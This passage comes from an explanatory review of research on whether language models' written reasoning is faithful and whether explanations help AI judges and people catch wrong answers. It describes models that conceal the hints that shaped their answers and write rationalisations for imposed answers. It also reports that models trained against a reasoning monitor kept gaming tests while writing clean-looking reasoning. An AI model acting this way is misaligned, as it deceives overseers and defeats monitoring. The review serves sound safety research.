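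A model may reach an answer first and then write reasoning that leads to it, which is called post-hoc rationalisation. Readers can't detect this from the text alone, because a good rationalisation reads just like a genuine derivation. Testers therefore change the model's answer by a means they control, then check whether the reasoning changes to support the new answer and whether it mentions what caused the change.

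### Pushing the answer through the prompt

Turpin and colleagues ran the first well-known test of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They reordered the answer options in a prompt's worked examples so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for a new question, even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, according to Barez and colleagues. The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong options without ever mentioning the pattern.

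Only the order of the options had changed, so the experimenters knew that the reasoning left out a cause of the answer. But a reader who knew the subject might still have caught the error by finding the false step in the reasoning.

Both models are long obsolete, but newer ones have a similar weakness. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes an experiment in which 38 models took 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with or without an irrelevant passage in the question. The passage lowered accuracy, but the explanations stayed coherent and the models kept giving consistent answers when asked again. Neither tidy prose nor a repeated answer would have warned a reader. (An irrelevant passage doesn't favour a particular answer, so this is a test of distraction more than of bias.)

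### Asking a comparison both ways round

Arcuschin and colleagues tested models without misleading prompts in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Unless X and Y are the same size, one answer must be yes and the other no. Sometimes a model answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a sensible-looking argument each time.

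A single contradiction might be a slip, so the researchers looked for contradictions that were part of a systematic lean towards one answer. They found these in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The rate was 2.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and below 0.5% for ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate, 0.04%, when it reasoned at length before answering.

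This test comes closest to the exchange in which DeepSeek-V3 defended first one reply and then the other. It is also easy to run, because the tester doesn't need to know the right answer to see that one of the two arguments must be wrong. However, a low rate only means the model rarely contradicts itself. A model that wrongly treats X as bigger will give consistent answers to both questions and pass, even if it argues persuasively for the mistake.

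### Planting a hint

Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, put an answer into the prompt as a hint. When a model adopted that answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

At these rates, a reader learns little when the reasoning doesn't mention a hint. Suppose that hints change 20% of a model's answers, and that the reasoning mentions 25% of the hints that change an answer and none of the others. Out of 100 answers, the reasoning would leave out the hint in 95, and the hint would have changed 15 of those. So when the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the chance that the hint changed the answer is still about 16%, only slightly below the 20% before reading.

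The reasoning can also contain false steps that lead to the hinted answer. Barez and colleagues describe a case from Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4. When the researchers traced its internal activity, they found that it had worked backwards, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value would lead to 4.

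Zaman and Srivastava warn that hint tests may make reasoning look less faithful than it is. One possible reason is that a hint may only tip the balance between two options the model already had some reason to choose, so the reasons it writes down may be real but incomplete. How often a model mentions hints also depends heavily on the set-up. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned them 59% of the time in a study by Chua and Evans, but 39% in one by Chen and colleagues. Chua and Evans also found that DeepSeek-V3, which lacks R1's training in reasoning, mentioned them only 7% of the time.

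Training a model to reason seems to make it mention planted hints more often. But a high rate would not make the rest of its reasoning trustworthy, because a model could mention every hint and still leave out other influences.

### Removing or replacing the reasoning

Another approach is to change the reasoning itself. Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then asked for the final answer. If the answer stays the same, the model did not need the changed text. Larger models sometimes ignored their reasoning altogether.

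The result is hard to interpret. A model may know that 12 is the square root of 144 and also be able to work it out, so deleting the line "144 = 12 × 12" doesn't change the answer. As with components A and B in the previous section, this shows that the step was not necessary, but the model may still have used it. Barez and colleagues add that a model may give a different answer just because the edited text is unlike anything it would write.

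Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tried both removal and replacement. They used five small models: Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. There were four yes-or-no tasks:

- Anachronisms: does a sentence contain something from the wrong period, such as a soldier with an iPhone at Iwo Jima?
- Logical deduction: does a statement follow from the facts given?
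- Social chemistry: is an action socially acceptable?
- Sports understanding: is a sentence about sport plausible?

For each model and task, they took 50 correct answers and replaced the reasoning with either three dots or a version that GPT-5 had minimally edited to imply the opposite answer. The table shows the range across the five models.

| Task | Accuracy gained by reasoning | Answers changed by removing it | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
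|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | −10 to +12 points | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Logical deduction | 0 to +24 | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| Social chemistry | −1 to +3 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports understanding | +7 to +11 | 10–52% | 16–54% |

On anachronisms, the models could usually reach the same answer without their written reasoning, yet misleading reasoning changed more than half of their answers. A tester who only removed the reasoning would wrongly conclude that it had no effect, and one who only replaced it would wrongly conclude that it determined the answer.

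The removal test probably understates how much the models need to reason. On logical deduction, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen got 83% of questions right with reasoning and 72% without, yet deleting the reasoning in the removal test changed none of its 50 answers. One difference is that that test's prompt still contained worked examples with full reasoning, which may have helped the model.

### Predicting the answer before the reasoning starts

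Cox and colleagues then looked for the answer in the models' activations. The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they recorded the activation at the colon, before the model had written a word. From 500 training questions, they calculated the difference between two averages:

w = average activation before a "yes" answer − average activation before a "no" answer

This difference, w, is a direction in the space of activations. They scored 500 new questions by how closely each question's activation pointed in that direction. The result is an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen question the model goes on to answer "yes" scores higher than a randomly chosen one it answers "no". Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

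The AUC was above 0.9 for 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. It was at least 0.98 on anachronisms and social chemistry, 0.81 to 0.96 on sports, and only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Cox and colleagues point out that reasoning also improved accuracy most on logical deduction, which suggests that the models worked out those answers while writing. But reasoning helped almost as much on sports, so the pattern is not perfect.

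The probe must usually predict the model's answers even when they are wrong. The smallest Qwen got only 67% of anachronism questions right after reasoning, and a probe that simply picked up the correct answer from the question could not have predicted this model's answers with an AUC of 0.988. This is perhaps the most worrying result in the paper, because these are ordinary errors that nobody induced.

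However, a predictable answer doesn't prove that the reasoning had no effect. If a model always reasons from the same kind of question to the same answer, a probe could learn to predict the answer even though the reasoning determined it, so we also need the removal test. On anachronisms and social chemistry, both tests indicate that the models mostly had their answers before they started to write.

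### Steering the model to the other answer

To check whether the direction w affects the answer, Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and added a multiple of w to the model's activation at every token after the prompt. A positive multiple pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no".

Any large disturbance might make a model answer at random, which would change about half its answers to yes-or-no questions. The control was therefore a random direction of the same length as w and at right angles to it. At high strengths, steering along this direction also changed up to about half the answers. Steering along w changed more answers in every case, and the difference was largest for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, because the random direction changed fewer of their answers.

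In one example, a model had to decide whether a sentence about Lionel Messi was plausible. It stated a true fact and answered correctly without steering, but when steered towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, where the model invents a false premise from which the wrong answer follows. In non-entailment, the premises are true but the answer doesn't follow from them. For instance, one model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

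Anyone who follows the argument can catch non-entailment without knowing the subject. Confabulation is harder to catch, because the argument is valid and the reader has to know that a premise is false. Most people would notice a false premise about which sport Messi plays, but few would notice one about an obscure drug. A reader who can't check the premises may become more willing to accept the answer, as the AI judges in Cai and colleagues' study did for both correct and incorrect answers.

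Convincing false arguments were not the usual result, however. GPT-5-mini sorted the reasoning behind the steered wrong answers, and in a random sample of 200 it found 47 cases of confabulation and 40 of non-entailment. In 108 cases, the reasoning contained a false premise and the conclusion didn't follow anyway. Some of these texts were gibberish, which became more common with stronger steering. (GPT-5-mini labelled the remaining five as sound, which must have been mistakes. When it sorted the same sample again, 81.5% of the labels matched.)

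Cox and colleagues argue that steering did more than damage the models, since a damaged model would be unlikely to choose a false premise that fits its conclusion. That seems right for the confabulations. They also argue that the answer can bypass the written reasoning, based on cases of non-entailment, where the answer doesn't follow from the reasoning. This argument is weaker, because they kept adding w while the model wrote its final answer, which may have pushed it directly to "yes" or "no". They acknowledge the problem and suggest stopping the steering just before the answer.

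Steering shows that small models can write arguments for an answer imposed on them, but not how often models do this in normal use. When Cox and colleagues tried the method on GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason before answering, it had almost no more effect than the control. The probe's AUC was also lower than for the other models, except on anachronisms, where it exceeded 0.9. Training a model to reason may make it depend more on what it writes. But this kind of steering may also just work poorly on that model, since it failed even on anachronisms, where the probe could predict the answer.

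Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used sparse autoencoders to find the dictionary entries that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning. Removing these shared entries made the direct answer much less likely, while removing random other entries did almost nothing. But the amount of overlap poorly predicted the size of this effect. When overlap was above the median, the effect was above the median 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Finding the same concepts in the reasoning and the answer is therefore weak evidence that those concepts produced the answer.

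### Reasoning written for a known answer

Developers sometimes ask for rationalisation on purpose. When they have questions with good answers but no reasoning, they show a model each question with its answer and have it write the steps in between, to use as training data. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much seeing the answer shapes this text in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*.

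The simplest of their three measures is word overlap, the share of the answer's distinctive words that appear in the reasoning. Another is how well the reasoning lets a model recover the answer, though good forward reasoning should do that too. The third is the most interesting. At each word, they compare how uncertain the model is about the next word with and without the answer in view:

dependence = average of (uncertainty without the answer − uncertainty with the answer)

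If each next word of a text is much easier to predict when the answer is known, the answer is influencing the whole text, even if the answer's words never appear in it.

Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end made its reasoning more of a rationalisation, though it looked slightly less like one. On a scale set by reference texts, word overlap fell from 41.9 to 40.2, while dependence on the answer rose from 47.5 to 52.5. Peng and colleagues compare this to a person told not to think of a white bear. A simpler explanation is that the model has to know what to avoid in order to write around the answer, so the answer still helps determine each word. Testers who delete phrases that give away the answer therefore should not assume that the remaining text is independent of it.

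Peng and colleagues had more success when the model first wrote an outline of abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio", without stating results. Word overlap fell to 30.3 and dependence to 33.3. Qwen3-8B's score on a difficult mathematics competition fell from 70.0 to 33.3 after training on ordinary backward reasoning, but only to 44.2 after training on reasoning from a refined version of the outline method. Part of the decline probably came from the training questions, which included little comparable mathematics.

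Researchers have also used rewritten explanations to measure faithfulness. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* describes two such measures. In both, the model rewrites its explanation to support another option, then answers the original question again, given the new explanation. If the model changes its answer, the original explanation counts as more faithful, because the answer seems to depend on the explanation.

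The same result is also what we would expect if a model's explanations could justify any answer, because a model that switches has written a case for another option and then changed its answer to match. The test shows that a model will follow an explanation it is given, not that it followed the original one when it first answered. The two measures also disagreed on about half of the explanations, although one of them combines the rewriting test with two other checks and uses an arbitrary cut-off for calling an explanation faithful.

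### When the answer needs the reasoning

Rationalisation is only possible if the model has an answer to rationalise. On hard problems it may not have one until it has done the work. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compared three small models' accuracy with and without reasoning:

| Model | Algebra, direct | Algebra, with reasoning | Common sense, direct | Common sense, with reasoning |
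|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22% | 34% | 71% | 69% |
| Llama3-8B | 29% | 48% | 71% | 74% |
| OLMo2-7B | 24% | 53% | 62% | 77% |

OLMo2 more than doubled its score on the algebra problems, so its reasoning must have contributed something. Mistral gained nothing from reasoning on the common-sense questions. When it was confident in its direct answer to one of these questions, it wrote shorter reasoning, gave fewer grounds for rejecting the other options and was more likely to keep its original answer.

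A simple first check is to ask for the answer without any reasoning. If the model confidently gives the same answer, it may not have needed the reasoning. If it can't answer correctly, the reasoning probably matters, but its content may not be what helps. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved more problems after producing meaningless filler such as dots, apparently because the extra tokens allowed more computation. Replacing a step with a false one tests whether the step's meaning matters.

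Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted text into the reasoning of larger models trained to reason. They asked for lists in which each model almost always included a certain item, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then added a sentence to the reasoning that said to leave that item out. Some of these sentences gave a plausible reason, for instance that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Others were extreme and professed hatred of humans.

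| Model | Still named the item: plausible | Still named the item: extreme | Disclosed the reason: plausible | Disclosed the reason: extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44% | 26% | 35% | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7% | 8% | 71% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 8% | 14% | 1% |

Without the insertion, all three models named the item more than 99% of the time, so the text in the reasoning clearly affected the answer. This is good evidence against the view that written reasoning plays no part in producing answers. But the insertion is closer to an instruction than to an argument, so we can't conclude that models depend equally on each step of a long derivation.

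The last two columns show how the models responded when Hao and colleagues asked why they had left the item out. Most of their explanations gave an unrelated reason, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. The researchers seem to have asked this after every answer, including those that did name the item. If so, the disclosure rates are too low, especially for DeepSeek-R1. Even so, Qwen3-8B almost always left out the item and almost never gave the real reason. Someone who wants to know why a model gave an answer should therefore read the reasoning that came before it rather than rely on an explanation requested afterwards.

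### What a reader can still conclude

Unfaithful reasoning is not always worthless. Barez and colleagues distinguish three failures by how much each leaves standing:

| Failure | Example | How to detect it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-driven rationalisation | The model follows a hint and writes a derivation that ends in the hinted answer | Add hints or reorder the options | Nothing about how the model decided; the reasoning is actively misleading |
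| Silent error correction | The model calculates a side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, without comment | Read the steps closely | The answer is right, but the stated route to it may not be |
| Latent shortcut | The model adds 36 and 59 partly from memorised patterns, but describes carrying digits | Examine the model's internal activity | The account is incomplete but may be useful once someone has validated it |

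The second row applies only when the answer is right, and a reader often doesn't know whether it is. Someone who finds a 16 that turns into a 13 knows that the text is not a full record of the calculation, but still has to check which number is correct. The first and third failures can also look the same, since both may produce smooth, coherent reasoning. The classification is therefore most useful to a tester who has already found the cause.

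*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes data we can use to calculate a likelihood ratio for readers who have only the text. Two experts labelled the reasoning of four models as faithful or unfaithful, looking for signs such as skipped steps and one-sided explanations. They judged the reasoning faithful for 605 of 790 correct answers (77%) and 189 of 393 wrong ones (48%). The likelihood ratio is 1.6, so a "faithful" label raises the chance that an answer is correct from 67% to 76%. This improvement is useful but modest, even with experts doing the labelling. They may also have judged the reasoning for wrong answers more harshly if they could tell which answers were wrong.

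The labels are better evidence about the answers than about the models, because the experts could not see what happened inside the networks. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to asking people about faithfulness applies here too. But if we accept the labels, 189 wrong answers came with faithful reasoning and 185 correct ones with unfaithful reasoning, so correctness and faithfulness are poor substitutes for each other.

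### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

Overseers also read chains of thought to catch misconduct, such as tampering with a programming test to pass it. For this purpose, the reasoning has to mention the misconduct but doesn't have to be a complete account. Barez and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which reasoning exposed such cheating. But when developers trained a model to avoid reasoning that a monitor would flag, it learned to write harmless-looking reasoning and continued to cheat.

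Google reported a similar effect in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), after a training run mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, which alone would have looked like an improvement. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites the incident as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

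After the penalty, the reasoning looked better, but clean reasoning was weaker evidence of good conduct than before. A good test result may therefore no longer hold once a model has been trained further. A buyer should ask the developer whether any part of training rewarded or penalised the reasoning, and repeat the hint test on every new version of the model.

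## Testing whether explanations help people and AI judges reject wrong answers

Most people who read an AI system's explanation only want to know whether to accept the answer. Developers have far more answers to check than people could read, so they often have another model judge them. These AI judges grade benchmarks and provide feedback during training. If explanations make a judge accept more wrong answers, a model can get better scores without answering more questions correctly.

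Cai and colleagues built a test called JUPE to measure whether explanations help judges reject wrong answers. GPT-5.4 mini answered 180 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that often lead models to describe things that aren't there, getting 84 right and 96 wrong. Fourteen AI judges then rated each answer on a four-point scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The judges had the image and the question but no answer key. Each judge rated the same answers several times, with only the explanation changing.

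### More acceptance of right and wrong answers alike

The five kinds of explanation were the chain of thought GPT-5.4 mini wrote with its answer, a plain justification it wrote afterwards, persuasive rewrites of the chain of thought, generic text, and an explanation from a different question. The table shows averages over the 14 judges. A negative change in c means the judges accepted answers more readily.

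| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Change in c | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | – | – |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive rewrite | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Generic text | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| From another question | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

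With plain justifications, the judges' rejection rate fell by 12.7 points for wrong answers and 10.7 points for correct ones. Their accuracy fell only from 58.3% to about 56.5%, so the change would have been hard to notice from accuracy alone. Cai and colleagues call the effect plausibility capture.

If half of all answers are correct, these rates mean that an accepted answer has a 57% chance of being correct when the judges see no explanation and a 55% chance when they see a plain justification. The justification makes rejections more informative, raising the chance that a rejected answer is wrong from 65% to 70%. The judges' verdicts therefore still carry some information, but the judges accept many more wrong answers.

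Explanations can mislead judges even when the model isn't told which answer to defend. GPT-5.4 mini's chains of thought for answers it chose itself misled judges at least as much as the plain justifications did.

Explanations may still carry information about correctness, even though the average change in d′ was small. For plain justifications, the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.16 to +0.26, and a gain of 0.26 would be a real improvement on the judges' average d′ of about 0.6 without explanations. The shift in the criterion is much more certain, with an interval from −0.50 to −0.29.

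Explanations also led judges to reverse confident verdicts. Judges that had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation accepted it 36–39% of the time when it came with a plausible one. Judges sometimes change their minds for no good reason, but they accepted these answers only 10% of the time when generic text replaced the explanation.

A second set of questions shows how explanations can make decisions worse even when they carry some information. Twelve judges decided whether an answer named the right object in a photograph. Each photograph came with one correct and one wrong answer. In one condition, a red box marked the object that the answer named, as a helpful interface might.

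| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 13.7% | 80% |
| Plain justification | 57.5% | 4.0% | 77% |
| Plain justification and red box | 50.3% | 3.6% | 73% |

The average rates imply a d′ of about 1.7 without explanations, 1.9 with justifications and 1.8 with the box. These small gains may not be real, because d′ is unstable when a judge accepts nearly every correct answer. Even if the gains are real, the judges accepted answers so much more readily that their accuracy fell. The box pointed to a real object in the photograph, whether or not that object was the right one.

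### What the judges respond to

The generic text made judges slightly stricter, so the mere presence of an explanation can't account for the shift. Fluency can't account for it either, because the explanations from other questions made all 14 judges stricter even though they were about as fluent as the plausible ones by a standard measure. The shift seems to depend on whether the text gives reasons for the particular answer being judged.

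Deliberate persuasion had no added effect on average. Cai and colleagues used 41 techniques, including flattery, threats and appeals to authority, and had three models rate how much rhetoric each one produced. The ratings did not correlate with how far the judges' rejection of wrong answers fell. Threats, which produced the most rhetoric, lowered rejection by 15.2 points, and a dense presentation of information, which produced the least, lowered it by 14.4.

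Rhetoric may have an effect by itself. The persuasive versions were rewrites of chains of thought that already lowered rejection of wrong answers by 13.8 points, so the experiment shows only that rhetoric adds little to an explanation that already justifies the answer. The rewriting instructions also prohibited invented visual details, which a dishonest persuader might use. Still, a filter for manipulative language would miss most of the problem, because the plain justifications lowered rejection about as much.

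The judges relied at least partly on the images. When Cai and colleagues replaced the images with blank ones for 11 judges, d′ fell in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and explanation. Persuasive explanations also misled judges on 70 easy questions with invented wrong answers. The judges could answer 93% of these questions correctly by themselves, but the explanations lowered their rejection of the wrong answers from 84% to 77%. This set contains no correct answers, so it can't show whether the judges' discriminability changed.

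Explanations may inflate ratings of wrong answers more when they are presented in the usual way, as one continuous response that ends with the answer. In this format, explanations raised six judges' ratings of wrong answers by 20 to 23 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 14 when the answer and explanation were separate. Ratings of correct answers also rose more in the continuous format. A developer who has a judge grade whole responses should therefore also have it grade the answers alone and compare the results.

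### Two judges that resisted, and instructions that might help

The judges varied widely around this average. With explanations, the eight open-weight judges, which have 2 to 32 billion parameters, had a rejection rate for wrong answers about 20 points lower than without them. The rate fell by 4 to 13 points for four of the six proprietary judges and rose for the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna.

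Gemini 3.1 Pro barely responded to the content of the explanations, and its criterion moved by the same small amount with generic text as with real arguments. Plain justifications raised GPT-5.6 Luna's d′, its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, by 0.50. But generic text raised it by 0.29, so over half of the improvement may have had nothing to do with the explanations' content. With 84 correct and 96 wrong answers, the margin of error for one judge's change in d′ could be as large as 0.6. Luna also started from a d′ of only about 0.2, and on the photographs of objects it rejected fewer wrong answers when it saw explanations.

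Stronger models than any of these judges are now available, and Cai and colleagues set the proprietary judges to reason as little as possible, so a current model that reasons at length might do better. However, having six of the open-weight judges reason first had mixed results. Explanations influenced them somewhat less on the main scale, but the judges also rated wrong answers higher before seeing any explanation.

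Cai and colleagues tested five extra instructions on ten judges. Telling judges to be conservative about accepting answers raised their rejection of wrong answers by 25% on average, and telling them to work out their own answer first raised it by 13%. Warnings that the explanation might be biased or persuasive, and an instruction to summarise it, helped less.

These gains are relative. If the ten judges resembled the full group, a 25% increase would raise rejection of wrong answers from about 30% to 37%, still below the 42% without explanations. The reported benefit for correct answers is also hard to interpret because it uses a different baseline. Judges with the two better instructions accepted 11–12% more correct answers than judges without explanations, but explanations alone had already raised acceptance by about that much.

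The effects also varied by judge. The conservative instruction raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points, which more than undid the damage, but slightly lowered InternVL3.5-8B's. Such an instruction therefore needs testing on each judge it is used with, on both correct and wrong answers, since it might make the judge reject more of everything.

### What earlier experiments on AI judges could not show

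*An Assessment of Model-on-Model Deception* (Heitkoetter, Gerovitch and Newhouse, 2024) reported a much larger effect. GPT-3.5 and three Llama-2 models wrote over 10,000 explanations for exam questions in subjects such as statistics and psychology, each arguing that a wrong answer was right or that a right answer was wrong. GPT-3.5's accuracy as a judge fell from nearly 70% to 20%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

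Every explanation argued against the truth, so a judge that always believed the explanations would score 0%, and one that always believed the opposite would score 100%. The result therefore shows that GPT-3.5 usually followed the explanations, but not whether it could tell a good argument from a bad one, since it never saw an explanation that argued for the truth. It might have believed 80% of the misleading arguments and 99% of the sound ones, or 80% of both.

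Heitkoetter and colleagues included a useful control in which the "explanation" merely asserted that the answer was correct or incorrect. This was enough to mislead the smallest Llama-2 model most of the time, but it worked much less well on GPT-3.5. The small model was apparently copying the verdict, while misleading GPT-3.5 took something that looked like a reason.

The study by Ajwani and colleagues has a similar gap. It found that GPT-4's explanations made wrong answers more convincing to people, but it left out correct answers. People rated the explanations 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness, which is possible because an explanation can state only true facts and leave out those that favour a better answer. The study also used GPT-4 Turbo to identify persuasive strategies. This analysis found selective evidence in 79% of GPT-4's explanations for commonsense questions, and an attempt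 to reframe the question in over 90% of those for questions about how two sentences relate.

Ajwani and colleagues suggest protecting readers by detecting such strategies, but they also expect models to use them when explaining correct answers. If so, a reader who finds one learns little about whether the answer is wrong.

### People with an AI adviser

Experiments with people often compare AI recommendations with and without explanations. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) describes a stricter comparison, in which the control group also saw how confident the AI was. About 100 people in each condition judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance exam. For the reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time, and the explanations highlighted the words that supported its answer.

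On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and the exam questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as a shift in their criterion for accepting answers would.

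The AI's confidence score was hard to beat. For each kind of review, the researchers divided the AI's 50 answers at its median confidence. The more confident half contained 24 of the 42 correct answers but only one of the eight wrong ones. High confidence therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 4.6, though this figure is rough because it depends on a single wrong answer. A paragraph of explanation ought to do better than a confidence score, but many evaluations don't compare the two.

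People also preferred some assistance that did not help them. In the beer task, 70% called the AI useful when it came with expert-written explanations, compared with 57% when it showed only its confidence, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two.

*HIVE* (2021) reports similar results for images. Nearly 1,000 people used four kinds of visual explanation, including Grad-CAM heatmaps and methods that compare parts of a picture with parts of known examples. The explanations made people trust even wrong predictions, and people could not use the explanations to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE did not present the comparisons between parts in the way that the models use them, and left out how strongly each part matched. People might do better with this information. The objection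 does not apply to Grad-CAM, which makes no such comparisons.

In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) had 136 people judge an AI's answers to questions about short passages. People found explanations of correct answers more helpful than explanations of wrong ones, and rated their quality higher. But the passage was on the screen, so people may have marked down an explanation because they saw that the answer was wrong. Performance did not differ significantly between the groups, though two groups without explanations did better than those with several common kinds of explanation.

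People who trusted the AI less also tended to perform better, and performance was best with the heatmaps that people found least helpful. Pafla and colleagues point out that their AI was wrong half the time, so distrust helped. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, the most suspicious people would probably have done worst.

Jessica, a researcher who writes on a statistics blog hosted by Columbia University, objects to the common practice of calling it overreliance whenever a person accepts a wrong answer. If the AI is more likely to be right than the person, accepting its answer can be sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. The problem in these experiments is therefore that explanations made people accept more wrong answers without helping them identify which answers to reject.

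### Arguments for both answers from the same assistant

Explaining both possible answers might keep people from accepting the AI's choice too readily. The review experiments in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* tested this by marking the words for "positive" and for "negative" in different colours. Overall, this worked no better than explaining only the AI's choice. In another condition, the AI explained both answers only when it was unsure. Doubting the AI helps only if the person then finds the right answer, and although people in this condition agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, they were not significantly more accurate.

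In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tried the remedy with a language model. They gave 192 people two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants guessed an answer, then discussed the question with GPT-3.5, which they knew was usually but not always right. The model's answer was correct on three of each person's four questions. Half of the participants first read an argument for each answer.

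| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People who read both arguments | 73% |
| People who did not | 69% |
| The model alone | 75% |

The two groups of people did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, and neither was more accurate than the model. But those who had read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate when the model was wrong. Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss of accuracy when the model was right.

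The evidence that reading both arguments helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones is mixed. If it had helped, the gap between how far they moved towards each should have widened, but it did not widen significantly. A general reluctance to follow the model would also explain why they moved less. The accuracy result comes from an exploratory analysis of one question per person, so it needs to be repeated with more wrong answers.

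In a second study, 106 people each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and explanation, which were right 75% of the time, then had about 20 minutes to research the question online. Half of them also got a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to help check its answer.

The lists did not help. People with a list got 73% right, people without one got 74%, and a separate group of ten who had only web search got 73%. Accepting every answer would have scored 75%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would be useful to a non-expert, so better lists might help.

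More worryingly, doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers even when these were wrong. This held even for those who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for and favour evidence for what they already believe. A wrong explanation usually contains several true statements, and someone who verifies those may become more confident in the conclusion. Research still had some value, because people moved further towards correct answers than towards wrong ones. But the lists narrowed this gap, because people who had them moved less towards the correct answers and just as far towards the wrong ones.

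### When an explanation makes an answer cheaper to check

Some explanations help readers tell right answers from wrong ones because the reasoning can be checked and no valid version exists for the wrong answer. For example, if a model says that 91 is not prime because 7 × 13 = 91, anyone can check the multiplication in a few seconds, which is faster than searching for a factor. If the model wrongly said that 97 is not prime, any similar explanation would fail the check.

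The explanations in most of these experiments were not like that. Highlighting the word "sweet" in a beer review doesn't show whether the reviewer liked the beer. Pafla and colleagues cite Fok and Weld's argument that explanations based on feature importance rarely let people verify a recommendation. They note that highlights can let people verify an answer that is in the source text by showing them where to look. Their own experiment used such a task and found no clear benefit, perhaps because the passages were short enough for people to find the answer without help.

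There is some evidence that it matters whether people can check the AI's answer. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, when the AI was wrong, explanations raised people's accuracy on book reviews by 5% compared with showing only the AI's confidence, but lowered it on the other two tasks. People could spot most of the AI's errors about books unaided. The researchers suggest that people saw these obvious mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less. That would make the explanations less harmful, but not necessarily useful for checking.

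In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, people answered correctly 72 times although the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these conversations, they had drawn contradictory statements out of the model, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or both. In another 20, the model had switched to the right answer on its own. People who can question an explanation may find faults they would miss in a single paragraph. But this depends on the model contradicting itself, and stronger models may make consistent mistakes that questioning doesn't expose.

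An earlier positive result also looks weaker after reanalysis. Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could talk to a language model did better than people alone or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people were less often right if they exchanged more than one message with the model. People may have done well by giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's otherwise. This strategy is sensible, but it doesn't require evaluating an explanation, and it will work less well as models become able to answer every question their users can.

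A test of whether explanations make answers easier to check should therefore use questions that people can't answer unaided, measure how long people take, and include wrong answers whose explanations contain a false statement that a reader could detect.

### True statements chosen to defend a decision

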